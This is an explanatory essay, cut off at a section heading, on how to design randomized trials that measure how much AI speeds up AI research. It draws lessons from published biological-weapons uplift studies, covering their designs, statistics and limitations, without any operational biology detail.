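# Lessons from biological weapons uplift studies for designing AI R&amp;D uplift trials

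## What an uplift trial measures and why AI developers would need one

An uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much an AI system changes what people can do. Experimenters randomly assign people, teams or tasks to conditions with or without the system, then compare the results. Since 2024 several groups have run such trials on steps towards biological weapons, to find out whether a language model makes those steps easier. The companies that build the most capable models now face a similar question about their own researchers and engineers, who use AI systems in AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces new AI models. If AI systems speed up this work enough, new models could have dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared for them.

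Uplift is the difference between what people achieve with an AI system and what they achieve under a stated alternative. It can be zero or negative. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for such trials, lists conflicting definitions of the term. The research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI access, while the UK's AI Safety Institute has used the term for help to people who want to do harm. OpenAI rarely used the word, and when it did, it meant the improvement of one model over another.

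### A trial in miniature

Suppose a publisher wants to know whether an AI tool makes its 20 proofreaders faster. It randomly picks ten to use the tool and compares their speed with that of the other ten, who work without it. If it gave the tool to the enthusiasts instead, the comparison could mislead, because enthusiasts may be quicker proofreaders anyway. With random assignment, skill and enthusiasm differ between the groups only by chance, and the publisher can calculate how large a chance difference is likely to be.

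Everyone corrects the same chapter. The chapter is a proxy task, standing in for a year's worth of books that nobody could correct in an afternoon. The ten people without the AI tool keep their dictionaries, their style guide and an ordinary spellchecker, which make up the control condition. The result depends heavily on the control condition. If the publisher took the spellchecker away from the control group, the AI tool would look more useful even though it hadn't changed.

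Suppose the control group takes 50 minutes on average and the group with the tool takes 40. The speedup is the time needed without the AI system divided by the time needed with it, here 50/40, or 1.25x. But individual times vary, so the publisher also needs a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95 out of 100 repetitions of the experiment. If the times in each group have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the group's average) of 15 minutes, the interval for the average saving runs from a loss of about 4 minutes to a gain of about 24. Because that range includes zero, the publisher can't yet tell whether the tool helps.

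The trial was too small. Its statistical power (the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists) was only about 29% for a true saving of 10 minutes. Reaching the customary 80% would take about 37 proofreaders in each group. With ten in each, the minimum detectable effect (the smallest true effect that the trial would detect 80% of the time) is a saving of about 20 minutes, or a speedup of nearly 1.7x. The publisher would be wrong to conclude from its inconclusive result that the tool was useless. This mistake is easy to make when participants are experts, because experts are scarce and trials that need them tend to be small.

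### The decision that depends on the answer

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) explains why the speed of AI research matters for safety. Faster research brings forward both the benefits of AI and its destructive uses, but governments and other institutions don't speed up to match. Inside an AI company, automated researchers may produce more code and experiments than people can review. Safety research might also gain from these tools, but perhaps less than other research, because its progress is harder to measure.

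The large developers have written this concern into their safety frameworks, the documents in which they commit themselves to stronger precautions once a model reaches certain capabilities. Their thresholds differ in what they ask anyone to measure:

- Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tests in its system cards (the safety reports that accompany a release) for a sustained 2x acceleration attributable to AI.
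- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version of April 2025, has two levels for "AI Self-improvement". A model is at High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to how those researchers worked in 2024. Critical means full automation of AI R&D. One sign of it would be a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time that this took in 2024, kept up for several months.
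- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in the version of September 2025, has a level for AI use that has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. A separate level covers models that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

Only OpenAI's High level comes close to describing an experiment, because it specifies both the people (OpenAI's researchers) and the alternative (the help they had in 2024). *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* criticizes many capability thresholds for leaving open whether the human baseline already includes AI assistance. Anthropic's test depends on whether faster progress is "attributable" to AI. A company's research can also speed up because it hired people or bought more chips, so crediting AI requires an estimate of what would have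 happened without it. Random assignment is the most dependable way to get that estimate.

These judgements affect which safeguards a developer applies. In November 2026, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra was its first externally released model to meet the High threshold for AI self-improvement, and it applied what it called its strongest safeguards yet, according to the system card passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A developer that underestimates how much a model speeds up AI R&D will run a powerful system with too little monitoring, while one that overestimates it will slow its own staff unnecessarily.

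A trial on individual researchers would answer only part of this. Suppose half of a project's calendar time is human work and half is waiting for training runs to finish. If AI doubles the speed of the human work but doesn't shorten the waiting, the project takes three quarters of the original time, an overall speedup of 1.33x. Doubling researchers' speed therefore would not double the pace of AI progress. The speedup for researchers is still an important input, and developers currently estimate it mostly by asking people.

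### What developers use in place of a trial

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) argued that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this takes evidence from inside the companies. That seems right, because benchmarks score a model working on fixed problems without a researcher. Anthropic and OpenAI have released several kinds of internal evidence, but none of it includes a comparison group.

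Staff surveys require the fewest resources. Anthropic surveyed fewer than 20 people for each of the system cards of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In March 2026 it polled 130 research staff about a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, and the median respondent estimated that it made output about 4x as high, as gentic.news reported. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures the capabilities of AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the staff survey it cited provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR objected to the sample size, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also pointed out that Anthropic's argument focused on full automation and did not address the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before then. METR agreed that the risk from the model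 was very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence.

Even in larger surveys, respondents have to imagine a month of work that never happened. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about two quantities that people tend to confuse: speed, meaning how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and value, meaning how much more worthwhile work a person delivers with AI. A researcher who has an AI system build an interactive dashboard in ten minutes may have saved two days but gained almost no value, since nobody would have bothered with the dashboard without AI. The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the wording of the question. A survey could therefore place the same workforce well above a 2x threshold or below it, depending on whether it measured speed or value.

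METR also examined the seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew that an earlier METR trial had found a wide gap between perceived and measured speed.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, introduced in September 2026, grades work by the role AI plays in it rather than by how fast people feel they are working. It uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic drew on internal records such as Slack messages and concluded that Claude led 26%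 of its AI R&D work in August, up from under 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. It found no area at AL5. Anthropic acknowledges that the field has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

The index helps show who does the work, and the jump from February is too large to dismiss. But it doesn't measure uplift, because it doesn't account for how long the same work would have taken without Claude. Claude could lead a quarter of the work and finish it no sooner than people would have, or it could lead a small fraction that used to delay everything else.

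OpenAI has published more about activity. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday (an agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, and OpenAI counts eight hours of running time as a workday). The number of experiments per active experimenter was at its highest since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI acknowledges that its computing power had also grown, which by itself would allow more experiments. It also expects overall progress to lag behind these figures because the tasks that AI can't do become the new bottlenecks.

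The November 2026 follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates how often agents succeed on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. It varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI cautions that part of the rise may come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). Random assignment removes this kind of selection effect.

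OpenAI also asked its staff what they would hypothetically give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median respondent would give up 30% of the team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. Infobae reported that 27 of 28 researchers told the company they would rather work with its newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model. That comparison closely follows the High threshold, and the near-unanimous answer is some evidence, but the researchers were stating a preference and didn't have to live with the alternative. METR asked its own respondents a similar question about salary and considered the answers weak evidence. It suggested actually taking away people's AI access for a month with some probability, which would be close to a randomized trial.

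No randomized trial of AI assistance on a frontier developer's own AI researchers appears to be public. The closest is an experiment Google reported in 2024, in which 96 of its software engineers did one complex programming task. Those with AI features took about 21% less time, with a wide confidence interval. The participants were general software engineers, and the AI tools they used are now very old. Chan and colleagues recommend that AI companies run randomized comparisons, but warn that these take significantly more effort than surveys or benchmarks. METR adds that trials may keep getting more expensive, because the better AI becomes, the longer the control group needs to finish the same tasks without it.

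### Forty researchers and one question

AI developers can measure uplift more directly than biology experimenters can. Nobody can recruit bioterrorists for a study or let participants make a weapon, so biology trials use stand-ins, such as students or working scientists, on harmless or partial tasks. Every result then needs an argument about how far it applies to a real attacker. In an AI R&D trial, the people whose work matters are the developer's own employees. They can do their real jobs during the experiment, and the developer can examine what they produce.

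AI developers' employees are hard to study because there are few of them and their time is very expensive. They also already work with AI all day, so a control group would have to give up tools they say are worth more to them than a third of their colleagues. Employees may also prefer a particular result, since it could affect their employer's next release. Outside evaluators could help with this possible bias. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Anthropic plans to embed some in the company with access comparable to its employees'.

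Suppose an AI developer has trained a new model but not yet released it, and wants to know whether the model speeds up its researchers' work by 2x, so that what used to take eight hours takes four. Forty researchers volunteer for a trial. The developer could randomly assign twenty of them to use the model and compare them with the other twenty. It would have to decide whether the comparison group gets no AI at all, the previous model, or the tools of 2024, because each choice would give a different speedup. It would also have to decide whether to randomize people or tasks, which tasks to use, how much practice the volunteers should have with the new model, and what to do if the confidence interval for the speedup runs from 1.4x to 2.8x.

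## The RAND and OpenAI biology studies of 2024

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of whether chatbots help people plan biological attacks. In 2023, Soice and colleagues had three small groups of students without scientific training put their questions to chatbots, and concluded that the technology would make dangerous biology widely accessible. But the test had no control group using the internet without chatbots, so nobody could tell how much the chatbots added to an ordinary search engine.

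Two studies released in January 2024 compared participants who had the internet with participants who had the internet plus a language model. RAND announced its results on 25 January in a newsletter, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), and OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) six days later. Neither study found a statistically significant difference, which by convention means one that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time.

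Both studies tested models from 2023, so their results are out of date. By the end of 2025, RAND had published the opposite conclusion about newer models in Brent and McKelvey's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025). The studies' designs remain more relevant than their findings. They use experts' time in very different ways, and an AI developer planning a trial on its own researchers has to choose one of them or something in between.

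### RAND's twelve teams

For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest ran a red-team exercise, in which people play an adversary to find out what that adversary could do. They formed 12 teams of three researchers and gave each team one of four fictional scenarios, which set out the attackers' aims and resources. The attackers ranged from a doomsday cult to a private military company. Each team had seven weeks to write a complete plan, with up to 80 hours of work per member and no laboratory work.

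Three teams tackled each scenario. One had only the internet, and the other two also had a large language model (LLM) chatbot, LLM A for one team and LLM B for the other. Mouton and colleagues withheld the products' names because they were studying the technology in general and didn't want readers to draw conclusions about particular models. Assigning one team from each condition to every scenario was a sensible precaution, because the judges found some scenarios much harder than others and this kept any one condition from getting more than its share of easy ones.

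The teams were meant to resemble each other, so each was supposed to include a strategist, someone with relevant experience in biology and someone who knew language models. Every team, including those without a chatbot, received a two-page introduction to working with an AI assistant. Online, the teams could use only English-language sources and had to stay off the dark web.

Eight judges scored the plans, four of them experts in biology and four in security. The biologists rated whether the biology would work and the security experts rated whether the operation would, both on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They used a version of the Delphi method, a procedure for getting considered judgements from a panel:

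1. Each judge scored the plans alone.
2. The judges met for two days. For each plan, the judge with the lowest score explained it first, then the judge with the highest, and then the others added anything they had missed.
3. Each judge submitted a final score.

Mouton and colleagues found that the judges mostly agreed from the start, and suggested that judges in future studies could save time by discussing only the large disagreements. But discussion lowered scores by more than half a point on average, so a plan the judges didn't discuss would have had an advantage over the rest.

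The RAND researchers combined each plan's biological and operational scores into one viability score by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product. A low score on either part lowers the geometric mean more than it lowers an ordinary average, which suits an activity that fails if either part fails. One team, for example, scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, so its viability score was 2.37, whereas an ordinary average would be 2.88.

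### Results with and without a model

Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52 for viability, and teams with a model averaged 3.30, a difference of −0.22. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the models had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 64% of the time. An ordinary average of the biological and operational scores gives the same difference, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of formula.

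Apart from the averages in the last row, each number below is the viability score of a single team.

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The teams with LLM A beat the internet-only teams in two scenarios and lost in two, while those with LLM B lost in three. Teams with a model also averaged 0.75 lower on the biological score and 0.31 higher on the operational score, the components of viability, but both differences could easily be due to chance.

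With so few teams, one odd plan can change the result considerably. The three-person internet-only team in the fourth scenario used the first page of its plan to dispute the premise of the exercise, and Mouton and colleagues suspected that it had underperformed. Leaving out that scenario would move the difference from −0.22 to almost −0.6, though that isn't a reason to prefer the second figure.

None of the 12 plans was detailed and accurate enough for an effective attack, and the best scored 5.11. Mouton and colleagues suggest that planning such an attack may be very hard, that the participants may have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers, or that the format may have kept them from developing a realistic plan. In either of the last two cases, the trial could have missed a real effect of the models.

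The chat logs and interviews help explain why the models contributed so little. LLM A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to searching the web. LLM B answered more readily, but its users had to get answers in small pieces and check them. One team with LLM A said that the model "just saves time" and offered nothing that wasn't in the literature. The study compared the quality of plans and didn't measure time, so saved time could affect the result only if a team used it to improve its plan. In AI R&D, saved time is much of what a developer would want to know about.

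Participants' opinions of the models were unreliable as well. The team that used LLM B in the first scenario reported getting the information it needed, but its plan received the lowest score of the 12. This is only one team, but the result is consistent with the gap between perceived and measured speed that METR found among software developers.

### Three extra teams

Mouton and colleagues also tested three teams with unusual backgrounds, all using a model on the third scenario. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models. One scored 2.12 with LLM A and the other scored 1.25 with LLM B, the third-lowest and lowest scores in the study. The researchers added the remaining team after noticing that the ordinary teams were struggling to get useful help. This team knew language models very well but had no background in biology or operations. It scored 5.24 with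 LLM B, the highest of all 15 teams.

Three teams with the same scenario and the same model scored 1.25, 3.24 and 5.24. Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team appeared to matter more than whether it had a model. They attributed the top team's success to diligent reading of the academic literature rather than to its skill with language models.

The top-scoring team started and finished later than the others, so only four judges scored its plan, and the plan never went through the two-day discussion. If the discussion had lowered its score by half a point, the average drop, the team would have ended at about 4.7. That is below the 5.11 of an ordinary team in the second scenario, but still more than a point above every other team in its own scenario.

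I would put some weight on the conclusion about team composition, but less than the numbers suggest at first sight.

Individual teams vary more than group averages do, so a four-point spread between three hand-picked teams isn't directly comparable with a 0.22-point difference between group averages. None of the three had a counterpart with the same background and only the internet, so we can't tell whether the models helped the inexperienced teams at all. Still, the ordinary teams also varied a lot, and AI researchers would probably vary a lot too.

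Mouton and colleagues were open about these weaknesses. Their own list of limitations includes:

- **Sample size.** They estimated that the study could detect a change of about one point in viability, and that detecting 0.22 points would take ten times as many teams.
- **Differences between teams.** Members had different deadlines, other commitments and different knowledge of the relevant research. Some teams also decided that their scenario's goal was out of reach and planned for a lesser one.
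- **Coarse scoring.** Two plans could both get a 4 for biology for completely different reasons.
- **Coverage.** They tested two models and four scenarios, and no models without safeguards or with extra training for the purpose.
- **Planning only.** A plan on paper leaves out the difficulties of carrying it out.

They proposed giving all teams the same background information at the start, which would remove some of the variation unrelated to the models.

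### OpenAI's hundred participants

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each cohort, it randomly assigned 25 people to use only the internet and 25 to use GPT-4 as well. RAND had randomly assigned teams rather than individuals.

Members of the control group could use websites, databases and their existing knowledge, but would be disqualified for using any generative AI. A proctor in the room watched the experts' screens. These measures guarded against contamination, which happens when a control group uses the AI help it is meant to go without.

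The students in the other group had the standard GPT-4 of the time, while the experts had a research-only version that did not refuse risky biological questions. Neither version could browse the web or use other tools. OpenAI put some effort into elicitation, which means getting the best help a model can give. Participants learned to ask for step-by-step reasoning and evidence and to recognize typical errors, and they had time to practise and ask questions.

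The study divided the creation of a biological threat into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote a task for each one. The tasks concerned different agents and processes, so that no participant's answers would combine into a usable whole. Participants did the tasks in random order, because they might get better at searching or using the model as they went along. They had five hours in total.

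OpenAI measured five outcomes. An expert from Gryphon Scientific scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy (whether it contained all the key steps), completeness (whether it contained the details needed to carry them out) and innovation. The expert used a detailed rubric for each task and didn't know who had used the model. A second expert confirmed the scores, and OpenAI checked them again with an automated grader. The study also recorded how long each task took and how difficult participants found it.

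If an answer missed an early step, the accuracy score gave it no points for the later steps in that part of the task. OpenAI reasoned that in practice an early failure would prevent everything after it. But Walsh (2024) pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that someone who made one early mistake and got the rest right could score about the same as someone who got nothing right.

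### Small gains in accuracy and completeness

Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. The gains in completeness were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI adjusted for the number of comparisons it had made, though critics disputed that adjustment. Innovation scores were low in every group, and GPT-4 didn't noticeably reduce how long tasks took or how difficult participants found them.

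OpenAI also counted how many people reached an accuracy score of at least 8, its chosen level of concern. More people with GPT-4 reached it on almost every task, but again the differences weren't statistically significant. OpenAI described the overall result as at most a mild uplift and acknowledged that it didn't know how large a gain would be dangerous.

In OpenAI's study, GPT-4 improved accuracy more for experts than for students, but only the experts had the version that didn't refuse, so their larger gain may have come from the model and not from their expertise. The cohorts also differed in their experience with AI, as about half the students used language models every day and very few of the experts did. Expertise could still matter. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with some training in biology may gain more than novices because they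 can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers.

Participants with GPT-4 may have scored higher on completeness because language models write at length, while people searching the web don't always write down every detail they find, even when they consider it important. OpenAI could not tell whether participants with GPT-4 knew more or had only recorded more.

Some people in the GPT-4 group never used the model, and others used nothing else. The study therefore measured the effect of having access to GPT-4, which may be smaller than the effect of using it. OpenAI defended this choice by arguing that real attackers may also ignore a tool that would have helped them. The same reasoning applies to an AI company, where a new model can speed up research only to the extent that researchers use it.

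Seven of the ten limitations that OpenAI lists concern how it ran this particular study. The students were older and better educated than it had intended, with a median age of 25. A sample of 100 could detect only very large effects. Participants had five hours, a limit no real attacker would face, although only two of them ran out of time. GPT-4 had no tools, people worked alone, the questions may not have captured every aspect of a stage, and students lost time to the model's safeguards. The other three limitations would apply to any study of this design. Such a study tests access to information and not physical work, doesn't cover new kinds of threat, and has no agreed threshold for a worrying result.

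OpenAI's sample was small partly for safety reasons. Every repetition of the study would expose more people to information about biological threats, so OpenAI wanted as few participants as possible. It also required background checks and non-disclosure agreements. A trial on AI researchers doing their normal work wouldn't teach them anything dangerous they didn't already know, so it wouldn't need to be small for this reason.

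### Long projects or short tasks

| | Mouton and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 36 researchers in the 12 main teams, 9 in the extra teams | 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students |
| Unit of randomization | Team of three | Person |
| Time | Seven weeks, up to 80 hours per person | One session of up to five hours |
| Work | One complete plan | Five separate tasks |
| Control condition | Internet | Internet |
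| Models | Two unnamed models with their usual safeguards | GPT-4; a research-only version for experts |
| Scoring | Eight judges, with discussion | Blinded graders with a rubric |
| Main result | −0.22 points for viability (9-point scale) | +0.88 for experts and +0.25 for students for accuracy (10-point scale) |

RAND's format used far more of its participants' time than OpenAI's did. RAND's 12 main teams could work up to 2,880 hours in total, and they produced 12 scores. OpenAI's participants had at most 500 hours in total and produced answers to about 500 tasks. The forty volunteers in the hypothetical AI R&D trial would make only 13 teams of three, so a developer that copied RAND's design would get about as little data as RAND did.

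Walsh observed that one or two people can grade a hundred answers to the same set questions, but grading open-ended plans takes a panel of experts who can assess whatever the teams come up with. He also thought the freedom RAND gave its teams made its results easier to generalize.

That freedom affected what teams produced. The best plan among the 12 main teams came from a group that found a way around some of the harder biology in its scenario and focused on the operation instead. OpenAI's participants could not do this, because each task specified the problem to solve. Research is closer to RAND's exercise in this respect, because a good researcher often saves more time by dropping a bad approach than by carrying it out quickly. A set of half-hour tasks would not measure that saving.

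RAND's study found a small loss and OpenAI's found small gains, but these results may not conflict. RAND's study could detect only changes of about one point, so it would probably have missed gains as small as OpenAI's, even allowing for the different scales. OpenAI suggested that its research-only model, larger sample, different scoring and shorter individual tasks might explain the difference. Because the studies differed in all these ways at once, nobody can tell which, if any, mattered.

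The studies were also not fully independent. Gryphon Scientific supplied 18 of RAND's 45 participants and two of its eight judges, and it wrote and graded OpenAI's tasks. Peppin and colleagues noted that the firm took part in most early studies of this kind. They also pointed out that every RAND team with a model also had internet access, so the study couldn't show how well people would do with a chatbot alone.

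Later trials in 2024 changed some of these choices. For the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI used questions about the same five stages but randomly assigned both experts and novices to use the internet, GPT-4o or a research-only version of GPT-4o. Because each cohort included users of both versions, OpenAI could separate the effect of refusals from the effect of expertise.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports Meta's uplift study of its Llama 3 models, which used a format between those of the two January studies. Teams of two had six hours to write a complete plan for a fictitious biological or chemical attack. Teams with a model could use it to search the web, read documents and run code, none of which GPT-4 could do in OpenAI's study. Meta ran a preliminary study to work out how many teams it needed. In the main study, it found no significant uplift, whether it pooled the results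 or analyzed each model and type of weapon separately.

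## Biology trials since 2025, with novices and with experts

The 2024 trials tested only written plans and answers, not laboratory work. Models then became much better at biology questions. By early 2025, according to METR, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Researchers have since tested whether models help beginners do laboratory work, and Anthropic has tested whether they help biologists with doctorates.

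### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial of this kind. The research organisation Active Site ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. It recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. Participants attended an average of 37 of the 39 four-hour sessions. In total, they spent more than 22,000 hours in the trial, nearly eight times the limit for RAND's 12 main teams.

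The model group could switch between the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block some answers. The control group had search engines, textbooks and videos, and Active Site blocked AI tools on its devices and network.

Participants worked alone on five tasks that stood in for the laboratory work of building a virus: measuring out small volumes of liquid, keeping cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. The materials were safe, and the tasks didn't form a usable procedure when combined. Active Site told participants the goal of each task but not how to reach it, and let them try as often as they liked. The primary outcome, meaning the result researchers commit in advance to judging a trial by, was success at all three of the cell, DNA and virus tasks.

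Participants knew whether they had access to a model, but almost nobody else did. An independent statistician made the random assignment, and participants went by code names. Two coordinators who played no part in the assessment collected the samples, and staff mixed the two groups' samples before evaluating them.

After the sessions ended, Hong and colleagues cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original figure, because they had given participants too little starting material. They were still blinded to who was in which group, so they could not pick the threshold that gave the result they wanted, as researchers in an open trial could. An AI developer could hide the groups from its assessors in the same way, although the assessors might recognize code that a model had written.

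### No gain at the end, some gains on the way

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these success rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Far fewer people succeeded than Active Site had planned for, and nine successes are too few to show whether models raised or lowered the success rate.

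The results for individual tasks are more informative. Some of the success rates below are calculated from the differences and ratios Hong and colleagues published.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring out liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 |
| Keeping cells alive | 55% | 69% | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 |
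| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The clearest gain was in keeping cells alive (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, the difference was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant (p = 0.025). But attendance could depend on how well people's work was going, so those who met the requirement may not be comparable between groups, despite the randomization. Hong and colleagues also tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, and they tested only for gains. Testing for losses as well would roughly double these p-values.

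The model group also succeeded with the cells about six days earlier on average. This figure treats people who kept trying without success as if they had needed the whole study period, so it reflects both faster and more frequent success. Participants worked on several tasks at once, so the time spent on any one of them is hard to interpret.

Because most tasks had few successes, Hong and colleagues combined all five in a further analysis after seeing the results. The analysis allows for differences in task difficulty and in people's skill. For a typical task of this kind, the estimated success rate with models is 1.42 times the rate without them. The 95% credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true ratio has a 95% probability of lying in this range if the assumptions of the analysis are right. The estimated probability that models help at all is 85.5%.

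This 1.4x multiplies the chance of success. It would raise a 10% chance to about 14%, whether or not the work went any faster, so it can't be compared with the 2x speedup in Anthropic's threshold for AI R&D. The upper end of the interval may be more useful than the estimate itself, because a trial that doesn't establish whether there is an effect can still rule out a very large one. Hong and colleagues read the upper end as likely ruling out average gains above 2.6x for novices with mid-2025 models.

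People who get most of the way through a task and then fail count as failures in all these figures, so Active Site registered an intermediate milestone for each task in advance. A larger share of people with models than without reached the milestones for keeping cells alive (75% against 65%), assembling DNA (29% against 24%) and measuring RNA (18% against 9%). In both groups, 13% reached the milestone for producing the virus.

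Hong and colleagues then divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, the share of participants who reached the step was higher in the model group. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further.

The count of 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it looks. The 22 results aren't independent, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four. Some steps also record only that a person had started, or had requested materials that might be wrong. When assembling DNA, people with models requested materials sooner than the control group but asked for the right ones at about the same rate. Still, the intermediate results are the best evidence in the trial that models helped. If Active Site had recorded only final success, it would have had almost nothing to report except nine successes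 in 153 people.

### Ten employees at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The researchers recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory and randomly assigned five to use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five to use only the internet. Each participant had two attempts at getting bacteria to produce a harmless protein, which took about three days.

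On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. Most of the difference came on the second day, when three of the five people with the model and one of the four remaining in the control group completed the work. If the model made no difference, four successes would be split at least this unevenly by chance about half the time.

The results after two attempts are harder to use. Romero-Severson and colleagues report four successes with the model and three without, but they also write that only one more person in the control group succeeded on the second attempt, which would bring that group's total to two. A human expert also helped participants who got stuck. This kept people working and let the researchers observe more of the procedure, but it gave the control group advice that it was supposed to lack.

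Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies shouldn't aim for statistical significance, because people and circumstances vary too much. They would rather record in detail how people work with an AI system. Their own participants, for example, complained that o1's long answers slowed them down. In early tests with a different model, the researchers noticed that its instructions often included pressing a red button on equipment that had none.

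A developer could use observations like these to improve a model or explain a trial's result. But a company that needs to know whether its researchers' speedup is closer to 1.4x or 2x still has to measure it.

### Novices at a computer

The effect was much larger when novices stayed at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave people questions and coding tasks from eight biology-related benchmarks, with time limits of up to 13 hours. The study had two sets of participants:

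- Ten people, mostly with degrees in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered questions from six of the benchmarks over two months. They alternated between working with models and working without them, so each person's results with a model could be compared with the same person's results without one.
- Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience did the long coding tasks. Each typically did one task, either with models or without.

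Accuracy rose from about 5% without models to over 17% with them, a factor of about three and a half. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so they grow faster than the chance itself. The gain is still large, and the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, excludes 1, which would mean no effect.

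On a test of practical virology knowledge, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while experts without models scored 22.2%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. But the novices had up to 90 minutes for each question and the experts had 15 to 30, so the comparison doesn't show that models make novices as capable as experts.

Models alone often did better than novices who used them. On a test of molecular biology, models alone scored 49.2% and novices with models scored 25.3%. Many participants tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when different models disagreed. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better. On questions like these, a trial may partly measure how willing people are to copy an answer.

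One long virology task showed no gain from model access, with the control group scoring 58.2% and the model group 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the published paper on which the task was based, so the control group already had information that a model might otherwise have provided. They also accidentally left a required section out of the instructions. An AI company's researchers usually start with far more background material than a novice does, so a trial that withheld their internal documents and code would probably overstate what a model adds to their normal work.

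The effect is large enough to be hard to dismiss, but only ten people were given most of the questions. Asking them more questions makes the estimate for those ten more precise but doesn't show how much results would vary among other novices. The ten also switched conditions in a fixed order rather than a random one. Zhang and colleagues logged the use of models on their own platform but couldn't rule out that people in the control condition had used other models elsewhere.

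### Why the laboratory results are weaker

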